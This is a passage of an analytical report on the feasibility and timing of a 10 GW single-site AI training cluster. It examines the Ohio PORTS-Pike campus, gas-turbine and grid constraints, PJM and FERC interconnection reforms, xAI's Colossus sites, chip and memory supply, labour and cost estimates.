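| Four buildings | 2.4 GW | Never |

PORTS-Pike looks less likely to be finished on time than to be delayed or only partly built. Finishing on time would require a developer that has yet to open a data centre to build at a record pace for four years. Most of the power supply also has neither permits nor funding. But even with nine buildings, the campus would be about twice the size planned for Fairwater Wisconsin.

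Even when complete, the campus might not be a 10 GW training cluster. OpenAI says it based the lease on its expected needs for "frontier training and growing demand for our products", but it has not said how it will divide the capacity between the two. The buildings should be easier to network than those on a campus with several tenants, because they share one tenant and one chip supplier. However, the companies have not announced a network that joins all 17 buildings.

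### Other campuses near 10 GW

Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana is further along but smaller. Meta is already building there and will use the site itself, so it does not need to find a tenant. Hyperion would need another large expansion, beyond the one already planned, to reach 10 GW.

Fermi America's planned campus near Amarillo, Texas, would be slightly larger than PORTS-Pike, at 11 GW. But the company had no revenue and no customers when it filed to sell shares in September 2025, according to Latitude Media. The announced size of a campus without a tenant is weak evidence that anyone will build it, and even weaker evidence about when.

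## Securing power and permission to build

Any developer planning 10 GW on one campus will face problems like those at PORTS-Pike, because public bodies have to approve the power plants, power lines and buildings. The power supply often takes longer to complete than the buildings, so it usually determines the earliest date the cluster can start operating.

### Ways to supply a multi-gigawatt site

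A developer can connect to the grid, build power plants on the campus, or start with one and add the other later.

| Source | Lead time | Largest scale so far | Main risk at 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5–10 years for major works | About 1.2 GW at an AI campus (New Carlisle) | Too little spare generation and transmission nearby |
| Large gas turbines | New reservations are for 2031 | 4.8 GW at one plant in Egypt | Delivery dates and gas pipelines |
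| Small gas turbines | Months if rented, one to three years if new | About 1.3 GW (Colossus 2) | Air permits and a limited rental fleet |
| Gas engines | One to two years | 0.6 GW in Jordan; over 2.1 GW planned in Texas | Thousands of machines to install and maintain |
| Fuel cells | Under a year for tens of megawatts | Under 100 MW at one site in 2025 | Cost and factory output |
| Solar with batteries | Two to three years | 1 GW of steady supply under construction in Abu Dhabi | Land |
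| New nuclear reactors | Ten years or more | 8 GW at one plant in Japan | Delay and cost |

The grid range comes from Song and colleagues, and the large-turbine date comes from a manufacturer. The other lead times are rough industry figures, mostly from 2025, and rising demand may have lengthened them since.

Large gas turbines matter most here because SB Energy's partner plans to use them in Ohio. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, reported that its orders and reservations grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. By July 2026 the backlog was 116 GW and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

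If that backlog keeps GE Vernova's factories busy until the end of 2030, the company will ship about 26 GW a year. A 10 GW campus that made all its own electricity would need about 12 GW of turbines, going by the ratio at OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas. That is about half a year of GE Vernova's output, but other buyers have already reserved it. A developer who orders now would get turbines in 2031 and still have to install and test them, so the campus would reach full power around 2032 at the earliest. To finish sooner, the developer would need to already hold reservations, buy someone else's, find a manufacturer with earlier delivery dates, or use smaller machines.

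A gas-powered site also needs enough pipeline capacity. Generating 10 GW would take about 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day with efficient plants, or over 2 billion with small turbines. A large interstate pipeline carries about 2 billion.

Power transformers are a lesser problem. In mid-2025, buyers waited about two and a half years for a large one, less than for a turbine. Developers can also order transformers while permits are still pending.

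Solar power avoids the wait for gas turbines but needs a lot of land. The Abu Dhabi project uses 5.2 GW of panels and a very large battery to supply 1 GW around the clock. A version supplying 10 GW would cover about 1,250 square kilometres, more than one and a half times the area of New York City, and most places would need even more land because they get less sun than Abu Dhabi. Solar is therefore more useful for reducing a cluster's gas use than for supplying all of its power.

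New reactors cannot be built in time to power a cluster this decade. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took 11 and 12 years from licence to operation and together added 2.2 GW. A data centre can instead buy power from an existing nuclear plant, but even Vogtle, the largest in the United States, has a capacity of only about 4.5 GW.

### How a large load joins the grid

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 13 states, including Ohio. A large data centre there goes through roughly these steps:

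1. **Request.** The developer asks the local utility for a supply. PJM (2026) keeps no queue of large loads. It relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, then assesses how likely each project is to go ahead. Twelve utilities presented such requests in September 2026.
2. **Study.** Engineers model what the new load would do to the surrounding grid and list the lines and substations it requires, known as network upgrades.
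3. **Agreement.** The developer commits to paying for the upgrades and provides financial security. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports that recent agreements often cover the expected cost of service over ten years.
4. **Construction.** The utility builds the upgrades. Long lines also need state approval of their route.
5. **Energisation.** The campus starts to draw power, usually in stages.

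A power plant that will sell to the grid goes through a separate study. PJM now has a temporary fast track, which closes at the end of 2027, for up to ten such plants a year. Each must have at least 250 MW, control of its whole site and a commitment from the state on its construction schedule, and must be able to operate within three years. Orrick estimates that going from request to agreement takes about ten months. The deposit of $15,000 per megawatt would come to $150 million for 10 GW, which is little for a $300 billion cluster, but the turbines are harder to get.

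Because large loads have no queue, a developer can approach several utilities about one project. The total demand that utilities report is therefore a poor guide to what developers will build.

### Federal rules and the offer to flexible sites

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between US states. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads. It proposed to define a large load as a single site with peak demand of at least 50 MW, so a 10 GW campus is 200 times the threshold.

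The orders did not change any grid operator's rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. They also left the states in charge of siting and permitting power plants, according to FERC's fact sheet. The effect on schedules depends on what each region does next:

| Region or body | Study time for large loads | Status |
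|---|---|---|
| PJM, current process | About two years | In use |
| PJM, "Fast Energization" | One year | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| Southwest Power Pool, central US | 90 days | FERC accepted it in January 2026 |
| US Energy Department | 60 days for sites that can cut demand or run their own plants | Proposed October 2025 |

PJM's proposal (2026) would save a year by studying power plants and large loads together and by asking for money earlier to discourage speculative projects. PJM wants a ruling within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that the other grid operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs.

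Some of the customers PJM wants to help think the plan will slow grid connections. Isabel Miller (2026), in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*, quotes a Reuters report that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned PJM's board of longer delays. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026), who works for an association of corporate energy buyers, also expects slower connections. These groups want fast connections, so their objections deserve some weight. Even if the plan works, it saves one year on a process that can take five to ten, because the utility still has to build the lines.

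Data centres that can tolerate power interruptions could save more time. In PJM, a data centre that wants full service would probably have to wait for every network upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Under a newer interim service, a data centre that shares a site with a power plant can connect earlier if it accepts interruptions. The Southwest Power Pool offers large loads a similar arrangement for up to seven years while it builds the upgrades.

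A training cluster can tolerate some interruptions because engineers can save a run and resume it later. If the grid operator cut off the whole campus for 100 hours a year, the owner would lose about 1% of its computing time, and connecting even one year earlier would far outweigh that loss. Frequent shortages would cause larger losses, and they are a real possibility in PJM. Its capacity auction for 2028/29, which pays power plants to be available, secured 6,831 MW less than the reliability requirement.

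The technique is still unproven at scale. S&P Global (2025) describes a 96 MW data centre in Virginia that Nvidia and its partners designed to reduce its computing when the grid is under strain. It was due to open in the first half of 2026 and has about 1% of the power of a 10 GW campus. An S&P analyst said operators have been reluctant to cut their load or switch to backup power because both are "tricky and a little risky".

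The terms for connecting large loads in PJM are also unsettled. In June 2026, PJM proposed a "connect and manage" system that would let large loads grow faster if their power use could be reduced during shortages (PJM, 2026). In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

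### What Colossus 2 gained from its own turbines

xAI's Colossus 2 is the best example of a developer finding alternatives to grid power. After buying a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state border in Southaven. Mississippi regulators let it run gas turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. The company connected the two sites with its own power lines and added Tesla batteries.

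xAI also rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Solaris had committed 1,140 MW, two-thirds of its order book, to xAI. About 900 MW of that was for a joint venture between the two companies, and the rest was at Colossus 1. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Cleanview counted about 1.3 GW at Colossus 2 in May 2026, roughly a year before that date, so xAI must have received turbines early, found other suppliers, or both.

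According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI installed about 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, while OpenAI and its partners took 15 months to install the same amount at Abilene. The turbines explain only part of the difference, because xAI started with an existing building. But a new grid connection of that size would have taken years.

The speed led to a dispute over air pollution. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that over 50 of the company's turbines in Mississippi had no federal air permit. State permission does not necessarily satisfy federal law, so a site can be running while its right to run is still in question. On-site turbines can therefore make a cluster operational sooner, but they also add a risk that a court or regulator will later shut some of them down.

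The method is hard to repeat at 10 GW. Colossus 2 went from no turbines to 1.3 GW in about 14 months, or 1.1 GW a year. At that rate, 10 GW would take nine years. A 10 GW campus would also need almost 300 turbines of the 35 MW type xAI first ran in Southaven, not counting spares, and nearly six times Solaris's whole 2025 order book. A developer could rent small turbines for the first gigawatt or two while waiting for large ones or a grid connection, but probably not for the whole campus.

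### Whether power or chips will run short first

Several forecasters, including Bye as well as Pilz and colleagues, expect power to limit the size of clusters. The long turbine backlog, PJM's shortfall, and the slow schedules for new transmission lines support this expectation.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks the United States can expand its power supply and that chips will run short first. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. It estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so the industry as a whole has been able to find power.

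The best argument for this view is that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so its owner can pay far more for power than other customers can. SpaceX has offered to pay $3.6 billion for grid upgrades at a proposed 6 GW campus in Arizona. At Bye's figure of $30 billion a gigawatt, the campus would cost $180 billion including chips, so the upgrades are about 2% of the total. A company in that position can afford to rent turbines, run inefficient engines or buy another customer's place in the queue for turbines.

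Money does less to shorten waits that depend on public decisions. A developer can get a turbine sooner by outbidding a utility, but it can't pay to speed up a hearing on a transmission line.

Three kinds of evidence would help to show which view is right:

- **Idle equipment.** Chips in storage because no building can power them would point to power as the limit. Powered shells waiting for chips would point to chips.
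- **Separate prices.** Rising rents for powered shells would indicate that power is scarce. The high prices SemiAnalysis expects Microsoft to pay SpaceX do not separate the two, because they cover chips and power together.
- **Missed dates.** If sites with their own power plants open on time while similar grid-connected sites slip, power is the likelier cause.

Both sides could be right, because they are often discussing different things. The country might have 50 GW available for AI across a hundred sites but no single site that can supply 10 GW. Patel's argument is therefore more relevant to a company's whole fleet of data centers than to a single-site cluster.

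### Why one site of 10 GW is harder than ten of 1 GW

A single 10 GW site would use up the spare capacity in its area and then need new plants and long transmission lines, whereas ten smaller sites could use spare capacity in ten parts of the grid. Arizona's attorney general told the Arizona Daily Star that SpaceX's campus there would need close to 20% of the state's generating capacity (Davis, 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). A 10 GW campus would need about a third of that capacity. Even in PJM, which bought about 138 GW of capacity in its latest auction, 10 GW is 7% of the total.

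A grid also has to cope when a large customer suddenly disconnects, because power plants then briefly produce more electricity than customers are using. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine fault on the transmission system. PJM (2026) called it the largest such event in its history and reported effects on voltage and frequency across the eastern United States. A 10 GW campus could disconnect about two and a half times as much load at once. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected during minor faults, and such a campus would probably need extra equipment to comply.

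A refusal also disrupts a plan for one 10 GW site more than a plan for ten 1 GW sites. A company that wants ten smaller sites can apply for fifteen and build ten that are approved. If it puts everything in one county, a single permit or lawsuit can hold up all 10 GW. Linking smaller sites avoids this risk, but the result is no longer a single-site cluster.

### Local consent

A campus needs approval from several bodies, each of which can delay it at a different stage. The zoning vote comes early and decides whether the land can be used for a data centre. Some counties and towns have adopted moratoria, which temporarily ban new applications and mostly affect projects that have not yet applied. A campus also needs an air permit before construction, and the requirements are much stricter if it burns gas for its main power supply than if it only has backup generators. Lawsuits can come at any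 point, even after a site has opened.

Public opinion of data centres has become less favourable. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from March 2026, in which 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, and a Pew survey from July and August, in which 54% said that data centres are mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Pew did not ask whether people would oppose a particular project, so the two figures measure different things.

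Opponents can also cite electricity bills. According to PJM's independent market monitor, current and forecast demand from data centres has raised the region's capacity costs by $29.4 billion for all customers.

It is hard to estimate how often opposition stops a project. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects alongside 96 sites from Epoch AI's database. These counts don't show what share of projects run into trouble, because AIAIAI.FYI's editors compiled the eight separately by hand, and Epoch AI's database leaves out projects that failed before construction began. A 10 GW campus would also attract more attention than most of the sites on either list.

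Members of Congress have also proposed pausing advanced AI development. A pause could delay a 10 GW training cluster, or remove the reason to build it, even if the site had all its power and permits.

### Colossus 3: a 6 GW test in Arizona

SpaceX's proposed campus in Cochise County, in south-east Arizona, faces most of these problems. The company has requested up to 6 GW, almost five times the power of Colossus 2 in June 2026, for a site of about 750 acres. Musk named the campus Colossus 3 on 27 November.

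SpaceX says it would pay for the $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and that the project would bring 1,000 jobs and use treated wastewater. The campus would reportedly cost $50 billion. That probably excludes the chips, because by Bye's figures the buildings and equipment for 6 GW would cost about $60 billion without them.

The local electricity cooperative cannot yet generate 6 GW. Voltgrid News cites a report by the Phoenix radio station KJZZ that the campus would run on gas turbines until the cooperative can. SpaceX does not appear to have confirmed this for Arizona. The Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, must approve the energy contracts. State environmental, water and geological agencies must also review the application.

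| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Attorney General Kris Mayes asks the county to delay its vote |
| 1 December | County supervisors vote 3–0 to send a letter dismissing the request |
| 4 December | Focal News reports that Mayes may use other laws against the project |
| 9 December | The county's Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote |

The supervisors wrote that Mayes's request merited "no more consideration" than a letter from any private citizen living outside the county. De Leon (2026), in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*, reports that nearly all 15 speakers at the meeting criticised the letter or the board, or raised concerns about the data centre. Before voting, the supervisors removed a sentence about the county's responsibility to weigh the economic benefits. The vote shows that strong opposition at a public meeting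 does not always persuade elected officials, though the supervisors were voting on a letter, not on whether to approve the campus.

If a majority of the commission votes yes on 9 December, the project can proceed without a vote by the supervisors unless they appeal. Mayes has said she can't block the campus through zoning but could still challenge it under state environmental and nuisance laws, according to Focal News' *Arizona AG Kris Mayes Says Nuisance Law Could Challenge SpaceX's $50 Billion* (2026).

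As of 5 December, Colossus 3 has a site and a supportive county board, but no zoning approval and no approved power supply. If SpaceX started at the beginning of 2027 and added turbines at the Colossus 2 rate, the campus would reach 6 GW around mid-2032. Large turbines or a strong grid connection could make this faster. Even at 6 GW, the campus would have to grow by two-thirds to reach 10 GW.

### China and the Gulf states

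China is in the strongest position on power. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, roughly eight times as much as the United States, and its state-owned grid companies can build long lines without the same series of local votes. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but the reason is more likely to be restricted access to advanced chips than a lack of electricity. A 10 GW campus in China might therefore have its power well before it has enough chips.

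The Gulf states combine cheap energy and open land with governments that can approve projects quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought xAI was likely to expand substantially in the region and pointed to a planned site in Saudi Arabia with "plenty of land and power". The best-known project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, half the size of a 10 GW cluster. Gulf sites need US permission to import chips, and the war in Iran has made them riskier. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

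## Obtaining the chips, equipment and workers

A campus with permits and a power supply still needs several million chips, a network to connect them and thousands of people to build the halls. Chips are sold on a world market, so a shortage slows every AI data centre, not just the largest. Workers have to travel to the site, so labour is a problem more specific to a 10 GW campus.

### How many chips 8 GW of IT power supports

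Epoch AI projects that Stargate New Mexico will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents on 1.75 GW of IT power at the end of 2028. That is 2.9 million per gigawatt of IT power, so 8 GW would power about 23 million. Epoch AI projects a similar ratio for the Shackelford site, with 4.2 million on 1.4 GW, or 3 million per gigawatt.

Current sites have far fewer per gigawatt. Epoch AI's latest figures are 1.24 million for Abilene, 1.18 million for Colossus 2 and 0.79 million for New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips. The 2028 projection therefore assumes chips more than twice as efficient as Abilene's.

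That is a little optimistic compared with past progress. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, Abilene's ratio would reach about 2.6 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year, which would bring the ratio to about 2.2 million. At these rates, 8 GW would hold 17 to 21 million instead of 23 million.

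The number of physical chips a campus can run, as opposed to H100-equivalents, depends on each chip's rated power. Epoch AI multiplies this rating by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, so a 10 GW campus has about 4 GW for the chips. The next table applies that multiplier to three generations of Nvidia chips, though Epoch AI derived it from servers of the newest generation.

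| Chip and release year | Rated power | Chips on a 10 GW campus | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | 400 W | 10 million | 3 million |
| H100, 2022 | 700 W | 5.7 million | 5.7 million |
| B200, 2024 | about 1,000 W | 4 million | 9.5 million |

Each new generation of chips uses more power per chip, so the campus can hold fewer of them, but their total computing capacity still rises. If power per chip keeps growing 25% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, a 2028 chip will draw about 2.4 kW and the campus will hold only 1.6 million.

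Putting more chips in a rack reduces the number of racks but doesn't change how many chips a gigawatt can run. At 72 chips per rack, 4 million B200s would fill about 55,000 racks, each drawing an average of 144 kW. Doubling the power per rack would halve the number of racks but require stronger floors and more cooling in each row, so a hall designed for one generation may not suit the next.

### What share of the world's output one buyer would need

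Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. A 10 GW cluster with late-2028 chips would have slightly more than that on one campus.

Chip production is growing fast enough to make this less daunting than it sounds. According to a ranking on Voronoi, a data graphics site, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and Google shipped 976,000. Including AMD, Amazon and Huawei, the total was about 4.5 million. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the world would add about 33 million in 2026.

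Shipments of Google's chips provide a partial check on the growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Growth at that rate from Google's late-2025 figure would have given 1.9 million. The match is partly luck, because Broadcom's shipments of these chips had doubled in a single quarter.

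The table extends the 2.5-fold growth to 2029. In it, chips also get better each year, reaching New Mexico's ratio in 2028 and improving by 40% after that.

| Year of purchase | World output, H100-equivalents | What 8 GW of IT power would hold | Share of the year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 10 million | 29% |
| 2027 | 82 million | 15 million | 18% |
| 2028 | 206 million | 23 million | 11% |
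| 2029 | 515 million | 33 million | 6% |

If output only doubles each year after 2026, the 2028 share rises to 18%.

A share of 11% is large but has a precedent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million around then, so OpenAI had up to 11% of it. A company with that share of 2028's output would have to send nearly all its new chips to one campus.

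In practice, filling 8 GW would take more than a year. PORTS-Pike is scheduled to add about 1.8 GW a year, which would use 2.5% of the chip output projected for 2028. If capacity followed the growth trend of doubling every ten months, the last doubling, from 4 to 8 GW, would use about 5% of the chips made in those ten months.

### From wafer to rack

AI chips pass through several factories, and output grows only as fast as the slowest step. Each step takes weeks, but building more capacity takes years. A buyer who has reserved capacity can therefore get chips within a few months, while one without a reservation may have to wait for a factory to expand.

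| Step | Capacity | Growth | Time before the finished chip ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 nm process | 445,000 a quarter worldwide, late 2025 | Up about 80% in 2025 | 10 weeks from a finished wafer |
| Advanced packaging | 120,000–140,000 wafers a month at TSMC, 2026 | Over 60% more by 2027 | About 8 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | $11 billion a quarter worldwide, late 2025 | Sales roughly doubled in 2025 | About 8 weeks, up to 16 |

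**Logic wafers** are the silicon discs that carry the processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, so AI's share seemed to have plenty of room to grow.

Spare chipmaking capacity has shrunk. SemiAnalysis describes 2026 as a "silicon shortage phase" and lists TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers among the biggest constraints. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use an older process, but Google's and AMD's newer designs need the 3-nanometre process, which is also used for phone processors. AI companies can outbid phone makers for some of those wafers. To produce more wafers in total, TSMC needs more factory space and more of the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Adding that capacity takes two to five years.

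**Advanced packaging** joins the processor to its memory. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of TSMC's version, CoWoS, rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Epoch AI uses a forecast of 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026. TrendForce, a market research firm, gives a higher range for TSMC and expects other companies to add 50,000–60,000. TrendForce expects the severe shortage to start easing by 2027.

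Larger chips could use up part of that expansion. TrendForce warns that each new AI chip takes up more wafer and packaging capacity, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. If packaging grows 1.6-fold in a year, each packaged wafer has to deliver about 1.6 times as much computing to keep total growth at 2.5-fold. Performance per chip has been rising at about that rate, but if fewer chips fit on each wafer, the total will grow more slowly. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, arrives in volume.

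**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** feeds data to the processor. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The four largest AI chip designers bought over 90% of the supply by value in 2025, so they can't gain much more by outbidding other buyers. The memory companies can make more HBM by shifting production from ordinary memory, but that leaves less for phones, cars and game consoles. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

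Memory looks like the scarcest input because it was in short supply in both 2025 and 2026. Packaging was short in 2025 but should ease, and advanced wafers became short in 2026.

Racks are a smaller problem. If all the chips Nvidia shipped in one quarter of late 2025 had been B200-class and installed in 72-chip racks, they would have filled about 17,000 racks. A 10 GW campus would need a little over nine months of shipments at that rate. Installation can also be quick, as it was at Colossus 1.

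A campus needs more **networking equipment** as its number of chips grows, and it needs more for a single training cluster than for buildings that work separately. With one training connection per chip, as in Meta's cluster, a 10 GW campus would have 4 million connections leading into several layers of switches. Most links have optical parts at both ends, so the campus would probably need more than ten million of these parts. An owner who can't get them could still run each building as a separate cluster, so a shortage would delay a training cluster more than a campus.

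### Filling a campus in phases

It makes little sense to buy all the chips before the buildings are ready, because chips lose value in storage. The computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, so an owner who waits a year gets roughly 30% more computing for the same money.

Epoch AI's records show Abilene growing from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. It reached about a million in November. The 1.2 GW site took a little over a year to fill, while PORTS-Pike would take at least four years.

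A campus filled from 2028 to 2032 would contain at least two generations of chips, and probably three, if Nvidia releases a new one every two years or less. Nvidia's Hopper chips launched in late 2022, and Epoch AI dates the growth in Blackwell sales to early and mid-2025. As of October 2026, Rubin had only recently started shipping.

The first chips, released in 2027 and installed in 2028, would be about five years old when the last building opened in late 2032. Epoch AI found that, for designs since Nvidia's V100, the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs.

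A hypothetical campus illustrates how this affects the cluster. It adds 2 GW of IT power a year for four years, starting at New Mexico's ratio. Computing per watt improves by 40% a year, and each new chip draws 25% more power than one from the year before.

| Year | Share of IT power | Share of chips | Share of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 34% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 20% |
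| 3 | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 39% |

The owner might reasonably leave the first year's chips out of the largest training runs and use them to serve customers, since they provide only 14% of the computing capacity. But they make up 34% of the campus's chips, so if they are no longer on the training network, the campus fails the model question's 90% requirement. If the requirement counted computing capacity instead of chips, the campus would still fall short, but at 86% it would be much closer.

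A single cluster can combine different generations of chips. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 newer GB200s when Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called it the largest coherent cluster. But when all the chips get the same amount of work, the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Engineers can give older chips less work, but this is harder with three generations than with two, and harder still when the generations have different amounts of memory.

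Replacing the oldest chips would keep the cluster more uniform, but the owner would have to buy another 2 GW of chips and take buildings out of service while technicians installed them. If this began before the last building opened, the whole campus would start running at once later than planned.

H100-equivalents don't reflect some of these differences. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's specified peak rate of 8-bit operations. The measure leaves out memory and networking, so two campuses with 23 million H100-equivalents each could train a model at very different speeds.

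### Builders and electricians

Meta expected about 5,000 construction workers at Hyperion's peak, and Microsoft expected about 3,000 at Fairwater Wisconsin. PORTS-Pike in Ohio would need many more. It is projected to create 35,000 construction jobs, though that presumably covers the whole building period rather than the number of workers on site at one time.

Under its current plan, Hyperion would add an average of about 0.4 GW of IT power a year from the start of construction to late 2029, compared with 1.8 GW a year for PORTS-Pike after its first phase. If the peak workforce grows in proportion to the pace of building, PORTS-Pike would need roughly 22,000 workers at once. Pike County has about 27,000 residents, so most of the workers would have to come from elsewhere and would need housing. A standard building design and more factory assembly would lower the number of workers needed, while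 the gas plants and power lines would raise it.

Of the workers needed, electricians are the hardest to find. Data centres need unusually large numbers of them and compete for them with factories, power plants and grid projects. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so people who start one now will qualify around 2031. Contractors who want to finish a data centre before then have to hire electricians who are already working.

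If a third of those 22,000 workers were electricians, PORTS-Pike would need about 7,000, or less than 1% of the roughly 800,000 in the United States. But it would be hard to persuade that many to spend years in one rural area, whereas ten smaller sites could each recruit in a different region. High wages and good housing would help, and labour is a small enough part of the cost that a developer could afford both. A labour shortage is therefore more likely to slow construction than to stop it.

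### How a chip shortage affects the largest site

A chip factory's output can go to one large campus or to ten small ones. A chip shortage therefore delays a 10 GW site mainly by slowing the whole industry, though a rich company could give its largest site priority. A few companies own enough of the world's AI computing to make that possible. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025.

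The growth trend for the largest site requires its share of the world's AI computing to rise somewhat. New Carlisle had about 3.4% in March 2026, and Colossus 2 has about the same share now if output has grown as projected since then. A site would need about 5% to reach 8 GW in April 2029.

If the share stays at 3.4%, the largest site would reach 8 GW around the end of 2029, about eight or nine months later than the power trend suggests. If world output also slows to doubling each year, it would get there in early 2031. These estimates are rough because they depend on several years of projected chip sales and on a share based on only two observations.

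## What investment commitments say about dates

Several companies have announced investments that look large enough to put 5% of the world's AI computing on one site, but most of the announcements give no completion date. How much we can infer about timing from a commitment depends on who can still back out and when anyone has to pay.

### What 10 gigawatts would cost

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, cooling and electrical equipment, labour and land. A cluster with 8 GW of IT power has about 7 GW of server power, so it would cost about $309 billion, including $211 billion for hardware. Epoch AI's simpler figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power gives almost the same total.

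Other estimates are higher. Foxconn, which assembles servers, puts the cost of a data centre with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. This includes about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. The table applies both figures to IT power. If they refer to facility power, the totals are a quarter higher.

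| Basis | Total for 8 GW of IT power | Per year over four years | Per year over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, $44 billion per GW of server power | $309 billion | $77 billion | $51 billion |
| Foxconn, $47 billion per GW | $376 billion | $94 billion | $63 billion |
| Huang, $50 billion per GW | $400 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |
| Reported cost of the full Ohio campus | $500 billion | $125 billion | $83 billion |

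For comparison, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $116 billion in one quarter of 2026. The world's AI companies could therefore afford such a cluster together, but it would be a much larger share of any one company's budget.

*Nvidia Commits Up to $105 Billion to Finance OpenAI Ohio Data Center*, from the news aggregator SentiSense, gives $500 billion as an upper estimate for the Ohio campus. SB Energy's planned spending implies about $158 billion for the buildings without chips. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150–200 billion, according to a news item on Webull, a trading platform. Together, these figures put the cost of the whole campus at $440–540 billion if Nvidia's revenue is for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, or $310–360 billion if it is for all 8 GW. So $500 billion is plausible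 but may be too high.

Epoch AI's list of costs doesn't include power plants, which a 10 GW campus would probably need. Grid upgrades cost less. SB Energy and SoftBank have promised at least $4.2 billion for the grid around the Ohio site, about 1% of the campus's cost.

The spending would be uneven from year to year. Hardware is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's total, and the owner needs most of it only when a building is nearly ready. A developer can therefore start a 10 GW campus with a small fraction of the money, so starting one is weak evidence that the developer can pay for the rest.

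### Which commitments fix a date

Contracts differ, but the table shows the usual terms, from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Commitment | Who can withdraw | When payment falls due | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline pledge | Anyone who made it | Not until a contract follows | Stargate's $500 billion |
| Letter of intent | Either side, usually at no cost | After the parties sign a final contract | Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 |
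| Conditional investment | The investor, if the other side misses a milestone | At each milestone | The payments per gigawatt proposed in that letter |
| Chip order | The buyer, until the order becomes firm | Around delivery, sometimes with a deposit | Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers |
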